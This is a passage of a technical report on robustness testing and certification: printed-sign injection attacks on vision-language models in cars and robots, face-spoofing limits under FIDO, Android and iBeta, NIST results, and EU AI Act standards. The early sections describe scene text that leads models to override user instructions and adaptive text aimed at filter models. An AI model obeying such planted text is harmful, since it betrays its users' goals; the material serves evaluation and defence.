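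GPT-4o followed far fewer misleading texts in Chang and colleagues' tests than in the CHAI tests. One likely reason is that they gave the model an explicit user instruction that conflicted with the text, while the CHAI driving task asked what the car should do in the scene, and a sign is relevant evidence for that. Their basic attack also used small text in a corner of the image. With stronger wording, the average success rate against GPT-4o in image editing rose from 8 to 29 per cent.

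### Defences that still allow reading

Li and colleagues' blurring defence finds text in the image, has a language model rate from 0 to 1 how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction, and blurs any piece that scores above 0.7. The defence greatly reduces attack success, but the study doesn't measure how often it blurs legitimate signs.

The filter may also miss attacks that contain no instruction. In the CHAI tracking task, the added text was only a false label for a car. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that sorting text into harmless and malicious can't solve the problem, because even a harmless sentence shouldn't override the user's goal. A robot also needs rules that limit how text from its surroundings may change its behavior.

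*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) makes two copies of an image, replaces the text most likely to affect the model's answer with different irrelevant text in each, and checks whether the model gives the same answer to both. It reports a recovery rate of 68 to 75 per cent and a harm rate of 0.5 to 1.1 per cent, presumably the shares of wrong answers it corrects and right answers it spoils. The benchmarks consist of typographic attacks, so the harm rate may not apply on the road, where the method could replace the word on a real stop sign.

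Chang and colleagues' defence uses three models. One extracts the text, the second decides whether it should override the user's instruction, and the third makes the plan. Extraction alone raised the rate at which Gemini followed misleading text from 5.5 to 36 per cent, perhaps because it drew attention to the text. Adding the second model reduced the rate to 0.7 per cent. But the second model also receives the attacker's text as input, so an adaptive attack should include text written to mislead it.

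Burbano and colleagues doubt that authentication, which accepts instructions only from known sources, can solve the problem in public places. A household robot could have a list of people it obeys, but a car must respond to a road worker it has never encountered.

### How far the results apply to products

The CHAI tests used general-purpose models and a small indoor robot, not production cars. Burbano and colleagues justify their choice of models by noting that some commercial drone controllers can run them, but they leave models trained for a particular vehicle to future work. A conventional detector that recognises only a fixed set of signs can't follow a new printed sentence, so the attack applies only to products in which a vision-language model influences decisions. Such a product may have a separate emergency brake that stops it before an obstacle regardless of the model's output.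 In the tests on four production cars, attacks that had worked well on public detectors mostly failed, and CHAI's success rate could drop similarly on commercial products.

Testing a product directly would settle the question. As with stickers, a perturbation budget doesn't apply, so the protocol should limit the sign's size, position, language and word count. It should also state whether the attacker knows the operator's prompt and how many phrases they may try. The test has to use the real camera. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) feeds the attacker's text directly into a robot's language model, and describes its success rates as an upper bound because real text recognition makes errors.

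The buyer and supplier must also agree on the correct response to each sign before the test. For a delivery robot, they might decide that any sign may make it stop or wait, but never continue towards an obstacle it has detected. This rule would prevent the attack on the robot car, but anyone could still stop the robot with a printed sign, and the buyer would have to decide whether that counts as a failure.

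## Face recognition: spoofing tests with numerical limits

In a presentation attack, a type of physical attack, someone shows a photo, mask or other object to a biometric sensor, for example to unlock another person's phone. Tests against these attacks have numerical pass limits, unlike the tests on cars, lidar and vision-language models. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes alternatives to passwords, sets the rules for its certification scheme in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). At the stricter levels, a product passes only if each type of attack succeeds in at most 7 per cent of attempts.

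### Attack types and error rates

The usual test method comes from the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3*. The standard covers test methods, reporting and known types of attack at the sensor, but not the security of the whole system. Each photo or mask is a presentation attack instrument. Instruments made the same way from different people's faces form a species, so 15 paper masks made from 15 faces by one method are a single species.

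Some products only detect spoofs and don't check whose face it is. For these, the tester calculates two rates:

APCER = attacks of one species classified as genuine / all attacks of that species

BPCER = genuine faces classified as attacks / all genuine faces presented

The names stand for attack presentation classification error rate and bona fide presentation classification error rate. A complete face recognition system also compares the face with a stored one, so a spoof has to look real and match the owner. The corresponding rates are the impostor attack presentation accept rate and the false reject rate:

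IAPAR = attacks of one species that the system accepts / all attacks of that species

FRR = genuine users' transactions that the system rejects / all genuine users' transactions

The rates for genuine users are necessary because a phone that rejected everyone would stop every attack. Another common figure, the false accept rate, measures how often the system accepts strangers who show their own faces without trying to deceive it, so it does not measure resistance to deliberate attacks.

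Test rules also differ on what counts as an attempt. If the camera can't get a usable picture of a spoof, FIDO counts the transaction as a failed attack, while Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* leaves it out of the total. Suppose a phone accepts 9 of 150 printed photos and can't read 60 of them. Its acceptance rate is 9 in 150, or 6 per cent, by FIDO's rule and 9 in 90, or 10 per cent, by Android's. With a limit of 7 per cent, the phone would pass under FIDO's rule and fail under Android's.

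### How the FIDO test works

FIDO groups attacks into three levels by the effort they take. These are its examples for face recognition:

| Level | Time | Skill and equipment | What the attacker needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day | Layman, standard equipment | Photo from social media | Printed photo, photo on a screen, simple deepfake video made from one photo |
| B | Up to a week | Proficient, some specialised equipment | Video or high-quality photo | Paper mask, video on a screen, simple deepfake made from several images |
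| C | More than a week | Expert, custom-made equipment | High-quality photo or 3D data | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face, advanced deepfake |

Certification covers only Levels A and B. The test works like this:

1. The laboratory enrols 15 people and chooses six Level A and eight Level B species. It must tailor four of the Level B species to the product's technology.
2. It makes one instrument for each person and species, 210 in all, and checks that each is a usable copy of the person's face.
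3. It presents each instrument in ten transactions. A transaction may include several attempts and ends when the product accepts or rejects the face.

That gives 150 transactions per species and 2,100 in total. The limits depend on the certificate:

| Certificate | Limit for each species | Limit for all attacks together |
|---|---|---|
| Device component, levels 1 and 1+ | 15% (22 of 150) | None |
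| Device component, levels 2 and 2+ | 7% (10 of 150) | None |
| Remote identity check | 7% (10 of 150) | 4% (84 of 2,100) |

The remote identity check compares a selfie with the photo in an identity document. The test limits the rate at which a product accepts attacks, both within each species (kind of attack) and overall. A product that accepts one kind of mask in 60 of 150 transactions and resists everything else has an overall rate of 2.9 per cent, which meets the overall limit, but it fails the limit for that species. A product that accepts 10 of 150 transactions in every species meets each species limit, but its overall rate of 6.7 per cent fails the overall limit.

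A device can meet the limit for each species and still have a serious weakness for one person. If it accepts one subject's paper mask all ten times and rejects the other 14 masks every time, its rate is 10 in 150, which passes at the strictest level. The device certificate would not show that one subject in 15 had no protection against that mask.

Repeated tries also raise an attacker's chance of getting in. FIDO allows a remote identity service at most five transactions per user, but recommends turning such limits off during the test. If each try is independent and succeeds 7 per cent of the time, an attacker with five tries has about a 30 per cent chance of getting in. At 15 per cent per try, the chance is about 56 per cent.

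FIDO handles uncertainty more strictly for genuine users than for attacks. The false reject rate must be below 5 or 7 per cent, depending on the certificate, even at the upper end of an 80 per cent confidence interval. For attacks, the laboratory compares only the measured rate with the limit. An attack species with a true success rate of 10 per cent would pass the 7 per cent limit in about 11 per cent of tests, assuming independent transactions. FIDO expects suppliers to aim well below the limits so that they don't fail by chance.

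### How FIDO's limits have changed

The rules were much looser at first. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2018) required acceptance rates below 20 per cent for five of six Level A species and three of four Level B species, but only below 50 per cent for the remaining species at each level. A certified product could therefore accept one type of photo and one type of mask nearly half the time, and an attacker who knew this would use only those two.

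In 2020, FIDO lowered the limit to 7 per cent. A year later it added an easier level with a limit of 15 per cent, which loosened the minimum requirement again. It also raised the number of Level B species from six to eight, which widened the range of attacks, and reduced the number of test subjects from 25 to 15, so each result depended on fewer faces. In 2023 FIDO added deepfake videos shown on a screen, and in 2024 it added the remote identity certificate, with its overall limit.

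### Android's three classes

Android measures the same kind of success as IAPAR but calls it the spoof acceptance rate (SAR). A laboratory enrols at least ten faces and makes at least ten unlock attempts per face:

SAR = successful unlocks / (attempts per face × number of faces) × 100%

The rate determines the class of the phone's face or fingerprint unlock.

| Class | All species | Level A species | Level B species | Any single species |
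|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, formerly "strong" | Up to 7% | Up to 7% | Up to 20% | Up to 40%, ideally 7% |
| 2, formerly "weak" | 7–20% | Up to 20% | Up to 30% | Up to 40%, ideally 20% |
| 1, formerly "convenience" | 20–30% | Up to 30% | Up to 40% | Up to 40%, ideally 30% |

A Class 3 phone may therefore accept one type of attack in 40 per cent of attempts, as long as its other results are good enough. For example, if a phone were tested equally on ten species and accepted one Level B species 40 per cent of the time and the other nine 3 per cent of the time, its average would be 6.7 per cent. It could qualify for Class 3, but a 40 per cent rate for any species would fail every FIDO level.

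Android's test is stricter in another way. Before measuring the final rate, the tester looks for the position in which each spoof works best, moving it up, down and sideways in steps of 10 degrees. The tester also tries other changes, such as bending a printed photo at the cheeks, cutting out the eyes, changing the light or smudging the lens. The final rate is measured at the phone's weakest position. FIDO's instructions only call for natural variation between presentations, so a rate of 7 per cent isn't equivalent across the two tests.

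Android introduced the metric and the 7 per cent limit with version 9 in 2018. Biometric Update's *Android P to require 7 percent FAR standard for authentication with BiometricPrompt* reported that a weak biometric could still unlock a phone but couldn't authorise certain payments. Later rules divided biometrics into the three classes, and since Android 13 manufacturers have had to measure spoof acceptance even for Class 1. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats*, an independent laboratory must do the testing.

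Critics quoted in Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* argued that the limit for the top class should be closer to 1 per cent. The minimum test is too small to enforce such a limit reliably. Android recommends a margin of error of 5 percentage points, so a measured rate of 7 per cent could mean a true rate between 2 and 12 per cent. A phone near the limit could easily be rated either Class 3 or Class 2.

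### Stricter limits at a test laboratory

iBeta, a commercial test laboratory, sets lower limits for its own levels. According to iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*, Level 1 allows eight hours per subject or species, requires no expertise, and uses equipment found in a normal home or office. No attack may succeed. Level 2 allows two to four days and moderate expertise.

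iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) gives more detail about Level 2. A test of a spoof detector used ten subjects and five species, with up to $300 of materials per species, and at most 1 per cent of the 750 presentations could succeed. A test of a complete system used only six subjects and 300 presentations.

iBeta's *Rank One PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2023) describes one such test, on a Samsung Galaxy S20+ 5G. The testers made 150 attacks with each of five species and alternated every three attacks with one genuine presentation. They had up to 24 hours for each instrument. No attack succeeded, so the APCER was 0 per cent.

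This is good evidence that the system resists those five species, but zero successes in 150 attempts don't prove that the success rate is zero. By a standard rule of thumb, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval is 3 divided by the number of attempts, or 2 per cent for each species. The uncertainty is larger than that because the attempts used only a few faces. Biometric Update's *Incode aces iBeta Level 3 biometric PAD test* reports another perfect score, at a level with more sophisticated attacks. That score applies only to the attacks that iBeta tried, and a different mask would need its own test.

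### Large differences between attack types at NIST

A much larger study shows why each attack type needs its own limit. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 spoof-detection algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack recordings and 21,000 genuine ones, mostly still photographs.

The testers covered impersonation, in which the attacker tries to pass as someone else, and evasion, in which the attacker only tries to avoid recognition, for example being matched to a casino's watchlist. They disclosed only the attack types that several developers could detect well. The table shows the share of attacks that the best algorithm for each type missed when its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of genuine faces.

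| Attack type | Impersonation | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Photo on paper or a screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, with edges and hands out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | Not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 2 | Not tested | 12% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 5 | Not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
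| Undisclosed type 9 | Not tested | 5.2% |

No single algorithm achieved all these results, so any one product would do worse on at least some types of attack. A developer can catch more attacks by lowering the threshold for raising an alarm, but this also rejects more genuine users. To miss only 1 per cent of type 4 impersonation attacks, the best algorithm had to reject 20 per cent of genuine faces, far more than FIDO allows.

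The effort behind an attack didn't reliably predict how hard it was to detect. FIDO puts silicone masks in Level C, yet the best algorithm detected all 207 recordings of them in the impersonation test. Zooming in on a photo attack so that the edges and the attacker's hands were out of view increased errors for every algorithm. Some algorithms had apparently learned to detect the frame of the photo or tablet. Android's rules prevent algorithms from relying on such cues by requiring testers to keep borders and hands out of sight.

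Ngan and colleagues also found that adding up the scores of four accurate algorithms beat the best single algorithm on every impersonation type and most evasion types. Many algorithms did better with video than with stills. The study covered only software that analyses existing images, so its error rates don't apply to phones that use infrared light or depth sensors.

### Why face recognition tests can have a limit

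Successes in a spoofing test are easy to count. If a phone unlocks for a mask, the attack has succeeded. The tester doesn't have to calculate a braking distance or decide which frames matter, and can repeat the attempt within seconds.

The listed attack types and the limits on time, skill and materials make the results reproducible. Two laboratories can make similar paper masks and compare their results, and FIDO checks that the species they choose are roughly equivalent. Because each type has its own limit, a supplier can't offset a weakness against masks with good results against photos.

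However, a fixed list makes it easier for suppliers to prepare for the test. FIDO requires laboratories to give the supplier their recipes, procedures and materials well in advance. The supplier can then train its detector on the same materials, and a good result may not carry over to other materials. NIST kept some attack types secret to discourage such tuning. An acceptance test could combine a published list with a few undisclosed species at the same level of effort.

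### Eyeglass frames and other optimised attacks

Photos and masks copy the target's face, but an attacker can also compute a pattern that misleads the recognition model without looking like the target. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this with eyeglass frames in *Accessorize to a Crime*. With full access to the networks, they optimised the frames' colours over several photographs of the wearer. They favoured smooth patterns and introduced the non-printability score, which the designers of the stop-sign stickers later used.

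The frames covered about 6.5 per cent of the face image. Three of the researchers wore printed frames and tried to impersonate one target each on two networks. In four of the six combinations of wearer and network, the network identified the wearer as the target in at least 87 per cent of photographs. In the other two, it did so in about 16 per cent. When the goal was only to avoid recognition, the success rate ranged from 80 to 100 per cent.

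These networks chose among only 10 and 143 known people and had no spoof detector, so the figures don't predict success against a current phone. But the attack exposes a gap in tests that use only copies of a face. The wearer is a living person with a real three-dimensional face, who can blink and turn his head when asked. A detector that looks for flat photos or lifeless masks might miss the attack.

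Android acknowledges that its face test doesn't cover patterns or LEDs that mislead the model without copying the target's face. It says these attacks haven't yet worked against depth-based systems, but considers it plausible that they will, and plans to revise the test if they do. FIDO's list of face attacks includes no optimised patterns, and iBeta's typical Level 2 attacks are masks and 3D animation. A certificate from any of these schemes is therefore weak evidence that a system resists adversarial eyeglasses.

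FIDO's rules leave some room for a laboratory to add optimised frames, because four species must suit the product's technology. One suggested quality check is to confirm that an instrument is valid by using it to unlock a different system without spoof detection. A paper mask should pass because it resembles the target, but frames optimised for one network may not fool another, so the laboratory could discard a dangerous attack as a badly made instrument. Testing the frames on the product with its spoof detector switched off would avoid this. The laboratory would also need to specify its access to the model and the computing time allowed, since a materials budget doesn't limit an optimised attack.

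These tests also exclude digital attacks. FIDO's limits apply when an attacker plays a deepfake on a tablet in front of the camera, but not when he feeds the same video directly into the software, which is called an injection attack. For injection attacks, FIDO requires remote identity suppliers only to document their protections. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that iBeta now tests these attacks separately, under a European standard.

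Experts disagree about how much work remains on physical attacks. In Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved* (2026), a specialist, Allgrove, calls presentation attack detection "fairly mature" and describes injection attacks as the industry's main fear. In a presentation on FIDO certification, Schuckers (2025) calls presentation attack detection "still not a solved problem". NIST's results support both views, depending on the attack type.

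### Too few faces, and too similar

The eyeglass study had three wearers, too few to show how the attack would work across a population. In *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), Albert, Delano and colleagues examined physical tests of adversarial attacks that involved people. They found that researchers typically did very little physical testing, often treated it as an afterthought, and gave few details about the people involved. If all the subjects are similar, a test can miss a group for whom the attack works much better or worse.

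FIDO's rules partly address this criticism. Each of three adult age groups must make up 25 to 40 per cent of the subjects, and men and women must each make up 40 to 60 per cent. For spoofing tests, the laboratory must also report skin tone, but FIDO sets no quotas for it. Android requires at least ten different faces and advises testers to vary gender, age and ethnicity when looking for the phone's weakest point.

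With 15 subjects, each age group has only four to six people, which is still too few to compare groups. FIDO offers an optional evaluation with at least 245 subjects, in which the false reject rate must stay below 6 per cent for each age, gender and skin-tone group. But this evaluation measures only how often the product rejects genuine users, not how often it accepts spoofs of them. NIST's comparison by race and sex also covered only genuine faces. Neither evaluation would therefore detect a product that treats genuine users in every group equally well but is much easier to fool with masks of one group's faces.

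## European law and international standards: the duty to set a threshold

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". They must also withstand outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must include measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Article calls adversarial examples or model evasion. The Article prescribes no test or attack success rate, and the Act has no numerical limit like those for face recognition certificates.

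The duty to have a threshold comes from Article 9, on risk management. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The provider chooses the metric and the number, but must do so before the final test. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested for, so a buyer should at least be able to see them.

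### Which vision systems the Act covers

The Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways.

An AI system can be classified as high-risk under the EU AI Act through its use or through product safety law. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* lists the areas of use in Annex III, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and border control. Annex I lists the product safety laws. For this second route, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification*, the AI system must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and its assessment must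 involve a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check products.

The Commission's draft guidelines treat a system as a safety component if it has a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement doesn't change the classification, so a provider can't avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer.

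The Digital Omnibus on AI, published in July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), postponed the application dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems, 16 months later than planned. The Omnibus also postponed the date for Annex I products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

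| Vision system | Route | Does Article 15 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that matches passers-by against a watchlist | Annex III, biometrics | From 2 December 2027 |
| Face unlock on a phone | Outside the biometrics entry, because it only confirms a claimed identity | Usually not |
| Vision system that times lift doors | Annex I, if a notified body must assess it | From 2 August 2028 |
| Camera in a home appliance that only adds convenience | Outside both routes in most cases | Usually not |
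| Sign detector in a type-approved car | Annex I, but under separate vehicle rules | Not directly |

Industrial robots need a separate check, because the Omnibus also amended the Machinery Regulation.

### Type-approved cars follow other rules

Article 15 does not apply directly to the camera systems in cars, although the Commission's draft guidelines name lane assistance as an example of a safety component. Article 2(2) exempts vehicles that need type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model, from most of the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15. Instead, the Commission must take Article 15's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components.

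Cybersecurity in cars falls under UN Regulation 155. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cyber risks over the vehicle's life. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must assess the risks, protect against them, and do "appropriate and sufficient testing" of the protections before approval. The regulation sets no maximum success rate for attacks. Its example threats mostly involve servers, communication channels, software updates and external connections, so whether anyone tests the car with a stop sign altered with stickers depends largely on the manufacturer's own risk assessment.

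UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within its lane on motorway-like roads. It sets a system-level requirement that the active system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For cyberattacks, it refers to Regulation 155. The researchers who tested four production cars could not have used either regulation to decide whether two successful attacks in 30 combinations was a pass or a fail.

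### The draft European cybersecurity standard

The easiest way for a provider to show that it meets Article 15 would be to follow a harmonised standard. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, systems built to it are presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

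CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) is the draft standard on cybersecurity. It covers manipulated training data, manipulated model components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidential information, and flaws in the model. The provider first describes where and how the system operates, then identifies its vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and finally chooses measures and tests them. The draft has separate sections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling adversarial attacks. For a watchlist camera, the provider might use adversarial training to prevent attacks, an alarm for odd patterns on a face to detect them, and a human check of uncertain matches to control them.

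The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour, and gives the example of artificial noise in an image. A poster that covers a whole stop sign hardly fits this definition, and a laser that removes a pedestrian from a lidar recording doesn't fit at all. The draft's definition of model evasion is broader, covering any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs. Its definition of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in data that the system later processes, seems to include printed signs aimed at vision-language models. A provider that reads only the first definition could leave out most physical attacks.

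The draft says it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. A criterion can be objective without specifying a number. For example, "the provider set a limit in advance and the measured rate was below it" is objective because two auditors would reach the same answer. The chapter on testing includes sections on which attacks are relevant, what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. The section on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which leaves little room for limits for different products. The introduction also allows a provider to substitute another measure for a technique that isn't reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies the choice in its technical documentation.

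CEN members received the draft for public enquiry on 7 May 2026. DIN (2026), the German national standards body, took comments until 15 July. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for the draft gave 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. The first edition could still have gaps that reviewers have already pointed out. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary shortcut for AI standards that lets the two bodies skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and deal with comments in the next version. If they use it for prEN 18282, a complaint that the definition leaves out stickers would have to wait for the second edition.

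### How ISO/IEC 24029-3 would have a provider set a threshold

A second draft, ISO/IEC 24029-3, goes into much more detail about thresholds. It covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, and ISO (2025) circulated it in December 2025. By June 2026, voting had closed, but ISO still listed the standard as under development. It would be voluntary, and prEN 18282 doesn't make any other standard mandatory, so a provider could follow prEN 18282 without using ISO/IEC 24029-3.

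The ISO draft spreads the work over the system's life:

1. At the start, the provider specifies which disturbances the system should withstand, sets thresholds, and justifies them in writing.
2. During development, it adds thresholds for any new risks it finds.
3. Before release, it measures each disturbance separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations. It compares each part of the intended area of use with that part's own threshold.
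4. When it moves the network to different hardware, it should check that less precise arithmetic or other software hasn't pushed the results past the thresholds.
5. In operation, it regularly collects fresh data and repeats the assessment with the same thresholds, more often if the risk is high.

The third step matters for physical attacks because a sign detector might correctly read stickered signs in daylight and plain signs at dusk, yet fail on a stickered sign at dusk. Only a test of the combination would reveal this. Separate thresholds also prevent good results in sunshine from offsetting bad ones in rain.

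The first step has an exception: a provider that sets no threshold at the start must set one during development, after measuring the system's baseline performance. A provider could therefore attack its own prototype, find that 22 per cent of the attacks succeed, and set the limit at 25 per cent, still before the formal assessment. It would have to justify the number, but it could easily present a limit slightly above the measured rate as a realistic target.

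### Three forms of threshold, and how each can mislead

The draft describes three kinds of measurement that can lead to a pass or a fail:

| Form of threshold | What the tester measures | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Performance in normal conditions minus performance in difficult ones | The drop is below the threshold |
| Failure percentage | Share of test cases in which the system responds wrongly to a known disturbance | The share is below the threshold |
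| Critical probability | Estimated probability that a disturbance breaks the required behaviour | The probability is below the threshold |

A limit on the performance drop can favour a bad model, because a model with low accuracy has little accuracy to lose. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the top model falls from 93.68 per cent accuracy on clean images to 73.71 per cent under attack, a drop of 20 percentage points. The verifiably robust model from 2020 falls from 44.73 to 32.64 per cent, a drop of 12 points. With a maximum allowed drop of 15 points, the second model would pass and the first would fail, although the first is more than twice as accurate under attack. A test that limits the drop therefore also needs a minimum accuracy under attack.

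The failure percentage depends on what the tester counts as a test case. The draft does not specify this, so a provider could count frames, approaches or vehicles. Some of these tests do not need correct labels because they only check whether the output changes. Suppose a detector misses 30 of 100 clean signs and the same 30 after someone adds stickers. Its output has not changed, so its failure rate in a stability test is zero even though it misses 30% of the signs.

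The critical probability comes from reliability engineering, where the failures of interest are rare. To measure a one in a million event by plain sampling, a tester needs many millions of samples. The draft cites a method that splits the search into stages. The tester first finds the tenth of changes that most weaken the right answer, then starts from those and finds the worst tenth again. After six stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

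This works well for random disturbances such as sensor noise, but an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. In the earlier linear example with 3,072 inputs, suppose every weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and the right answer leads by 0.1. If each input changes by the full 8/255, up or down at random, the right answer loses its lead only about once in 200 million tries, so the model would meet a critical probability of one in a million. An attacker who knows the weights can shift the score by 0.96 and would succeed every time. A provider should therefore not use a probability under random changes as its threshold for attacks.

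### Measures that only compare models

The draft recommends against an absolute pass mark for two other types of measurement. One estimates how large a change to the input must be before it can alter the model's answer. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 points, and that lead can shrink by at most 4 points per unit of change in the input. No change smaller than 2/4, or 0.5 units, can alter the answer. But the tester has to estimate the 4 from samples. If the samples miss the inputs where the lead shrinks fastest, and the true value is 8, the answer is only safe from changes smaller than 0.25 units.

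The other type measures the curvature of the shape that a network's outputs form, on the theory that a simpler shape makes the network less sensitive to its inputs. A lower value may show that one network is more robust than another, but it doesn't give a rate of missed signs. According to the draft, testers should use both types to compare models, not to judge a single model.

### Two sentences on adversarial robustness

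The ISO draft's clause on measuring adversarial robustness has only two sentences. The tester can calculate the share of inputs that the network misclassifies when changes to them stay within a fixed maximum, called the perturbation budget. The tester can create these changes with methods such as FGSM, PGD or an interpretability technique.

The clause doesn't specify a budget, a number of steps or restarts, or how much the attacker knows, and it doesn't require an adaptive attack. A provider could comply with the clause's wording by running a single FGSM step against a network that rounds its inputs, where FGSM has no effect, and reporting a misclassification rate no higher than on clean data. AutoAttack's fixed settings or the checks researchers published in 2019 would have filled several of these gaps.

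The clause also fits stickers, lasers and printed instructions poorly, because the draft elsewhere describes adversarial examples as inputs with slight changes. The other parts of the draft are more useful for physical attacks. A provider can treat a sticker as a known disturbance, apply it to a representative set of signs, and compare the percentage of failures with a threshold set beforehand. The draft allows pairs of recordings that differ only in the disturbance, such as the same sign with and without a sticker. Comparing them would separate the effect of the attack from ordinary errors.

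### What formal methods add

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a network behaves as required for every input in a defined region, instead of testing a sample. The tester has to specify in advance exactly how the output may change, which statistical tests can leave implicit in the choice of data.

As ISO explains in the newer draft, formal methods can give guarantees but may leave some cases undecided. Statistical methods can explore more of the possible inputs and find counterexamples, but finding none proves nothing about untested inputs. For the verifiably robust CIFAR-10 model, proofs and attacks together left about 40 of the 10,000 images undecided. Whoever writes an acceptance test that uses proofs has to decide whether such cases count as passes or failures. Counting them as failures is safer, though it may fail a good network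 because of the proof method's limits.

A proof also needs a mathematical description of the attack, such as "every pixel changes by at most 8/255". To describe stickers on a sign this way, the tester has to define their size, position and colours, along with the light and the viewing angle. Even then, the calculation may be too large for a modern detector. For physical attacks, formal methods are more likely to supplement a statistical test than to replace it.

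### Should the provider choose the number?

The argument for letting providers set the threshold is that no single number suits every system. Suppose attackers fool a camera in 5 per cent of attempts. If an inspector catches nine in ten of those errors, 0.5 per cent of attempts get through, but at an unattended gate all 5 per cent do. The provider knows where its system will operate and what happens when it fails, while a legislator would have to choose one figure for border gates, lift doors and medical scanners. The ISO draft uses the same reasoning and bases the threshold on the task, the area of use, the context and existing good practice.

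Numbers in law can also become outdated. The FIDO Alliance has revised its limits for spoofing attacks several times since 2018. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines before publishing any harmonised standard for the Act, so a figure that depended on them might stay in force long after attackers had improved.

Opponents can reply that a provider has an interest in choosing a test it will pass, and that an easy test lets it meet even a strict-sounding threshold. A supplier of watchlist cameras could promise an attack success rate below 1 per cent and then test one weak digital attack on well-lit frontal faces. The result would be accurate, but it would be almost no guide to how the cameras handle someone wearing optimised eyeglass frames. Competition makes the problem worse, because a rival that tests honestly might have to publish a rate of 20 per cent in its instructions for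 use and would look less safe.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different choices. The provider's knowledge of the risk is a good reason to let it propose the threshold, but a much weaker reason to let it choose the attacks, the attacker's access, the viewing conditions and the unit of counting, since attackers won't keep to those choices. Spoofing tests for face recognition show that an outside body can set these test conditions, at least where it can list the attacks.

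### What auditors, notified bodies and standards can do about it

The Act requires technical documentation to include the metrics, test logs, and dated and signed test reports, so an auditor can start by checking the dates. If the threshold first appears in a document written after the results, it wasn't set in advance. The auditor can also ask for development tests that the provider left out of the final assessment. If ten attacks had high success rates in those tests and the provider then used an eleventh for the formal test, this would suggest that it chose an attack the model could resist.

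The harmonised standard published in October 2026 should help with these checks. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286 and notes that a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with Article 17, on quality management. The standard doesn't create the same presumption for Article 15, and a company with an orderly procedure for setting thresholds can still set a bad one.

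When notified bodies assess a biometric system under the Act, they can demand more tests, and they must run their own, as appropriate, if the provider's tests don't satisfy them. They can obtain access to the trained model if other ways of checking compliance have proved insufficient. This access would allow them to run a white-box test with an adaptive attack, which a provider has little reason to commission itself.

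However, for most Annex III uses outside biometrics, the provider assesses its own compliance without a notified body. A biometrics provider needs a notified body if harmonised standards don't exist or it hasn't fully applied them, but can choose self-assessment once it has. A vague standard could therefore make the tests less independent than having no standard. For products, Mondaq reports that the Commission's draft guidelines close a related gap, because a product stays in the high-risk category even if its manufacturer chooses internal control after applying harmonised standards.

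Standards can prevent this if they specify the test as well as requiring one. They could name a minimum set of attacks, define what counts as an attempt, and require providers to use an adaptive attack on defended models and report the worst condition alongside the average. ILNAS's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards body, includes two other drafts that could contain such rules, one on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision and one on conformity assessment. An earlier ILNAS list also included a draft on accuracy and robustness. In the July 2026 list, that draft's number belongs to a standard on transparency, and none of the European titles mentions robustness. The list covers only major standards, so the work may continue under another number.

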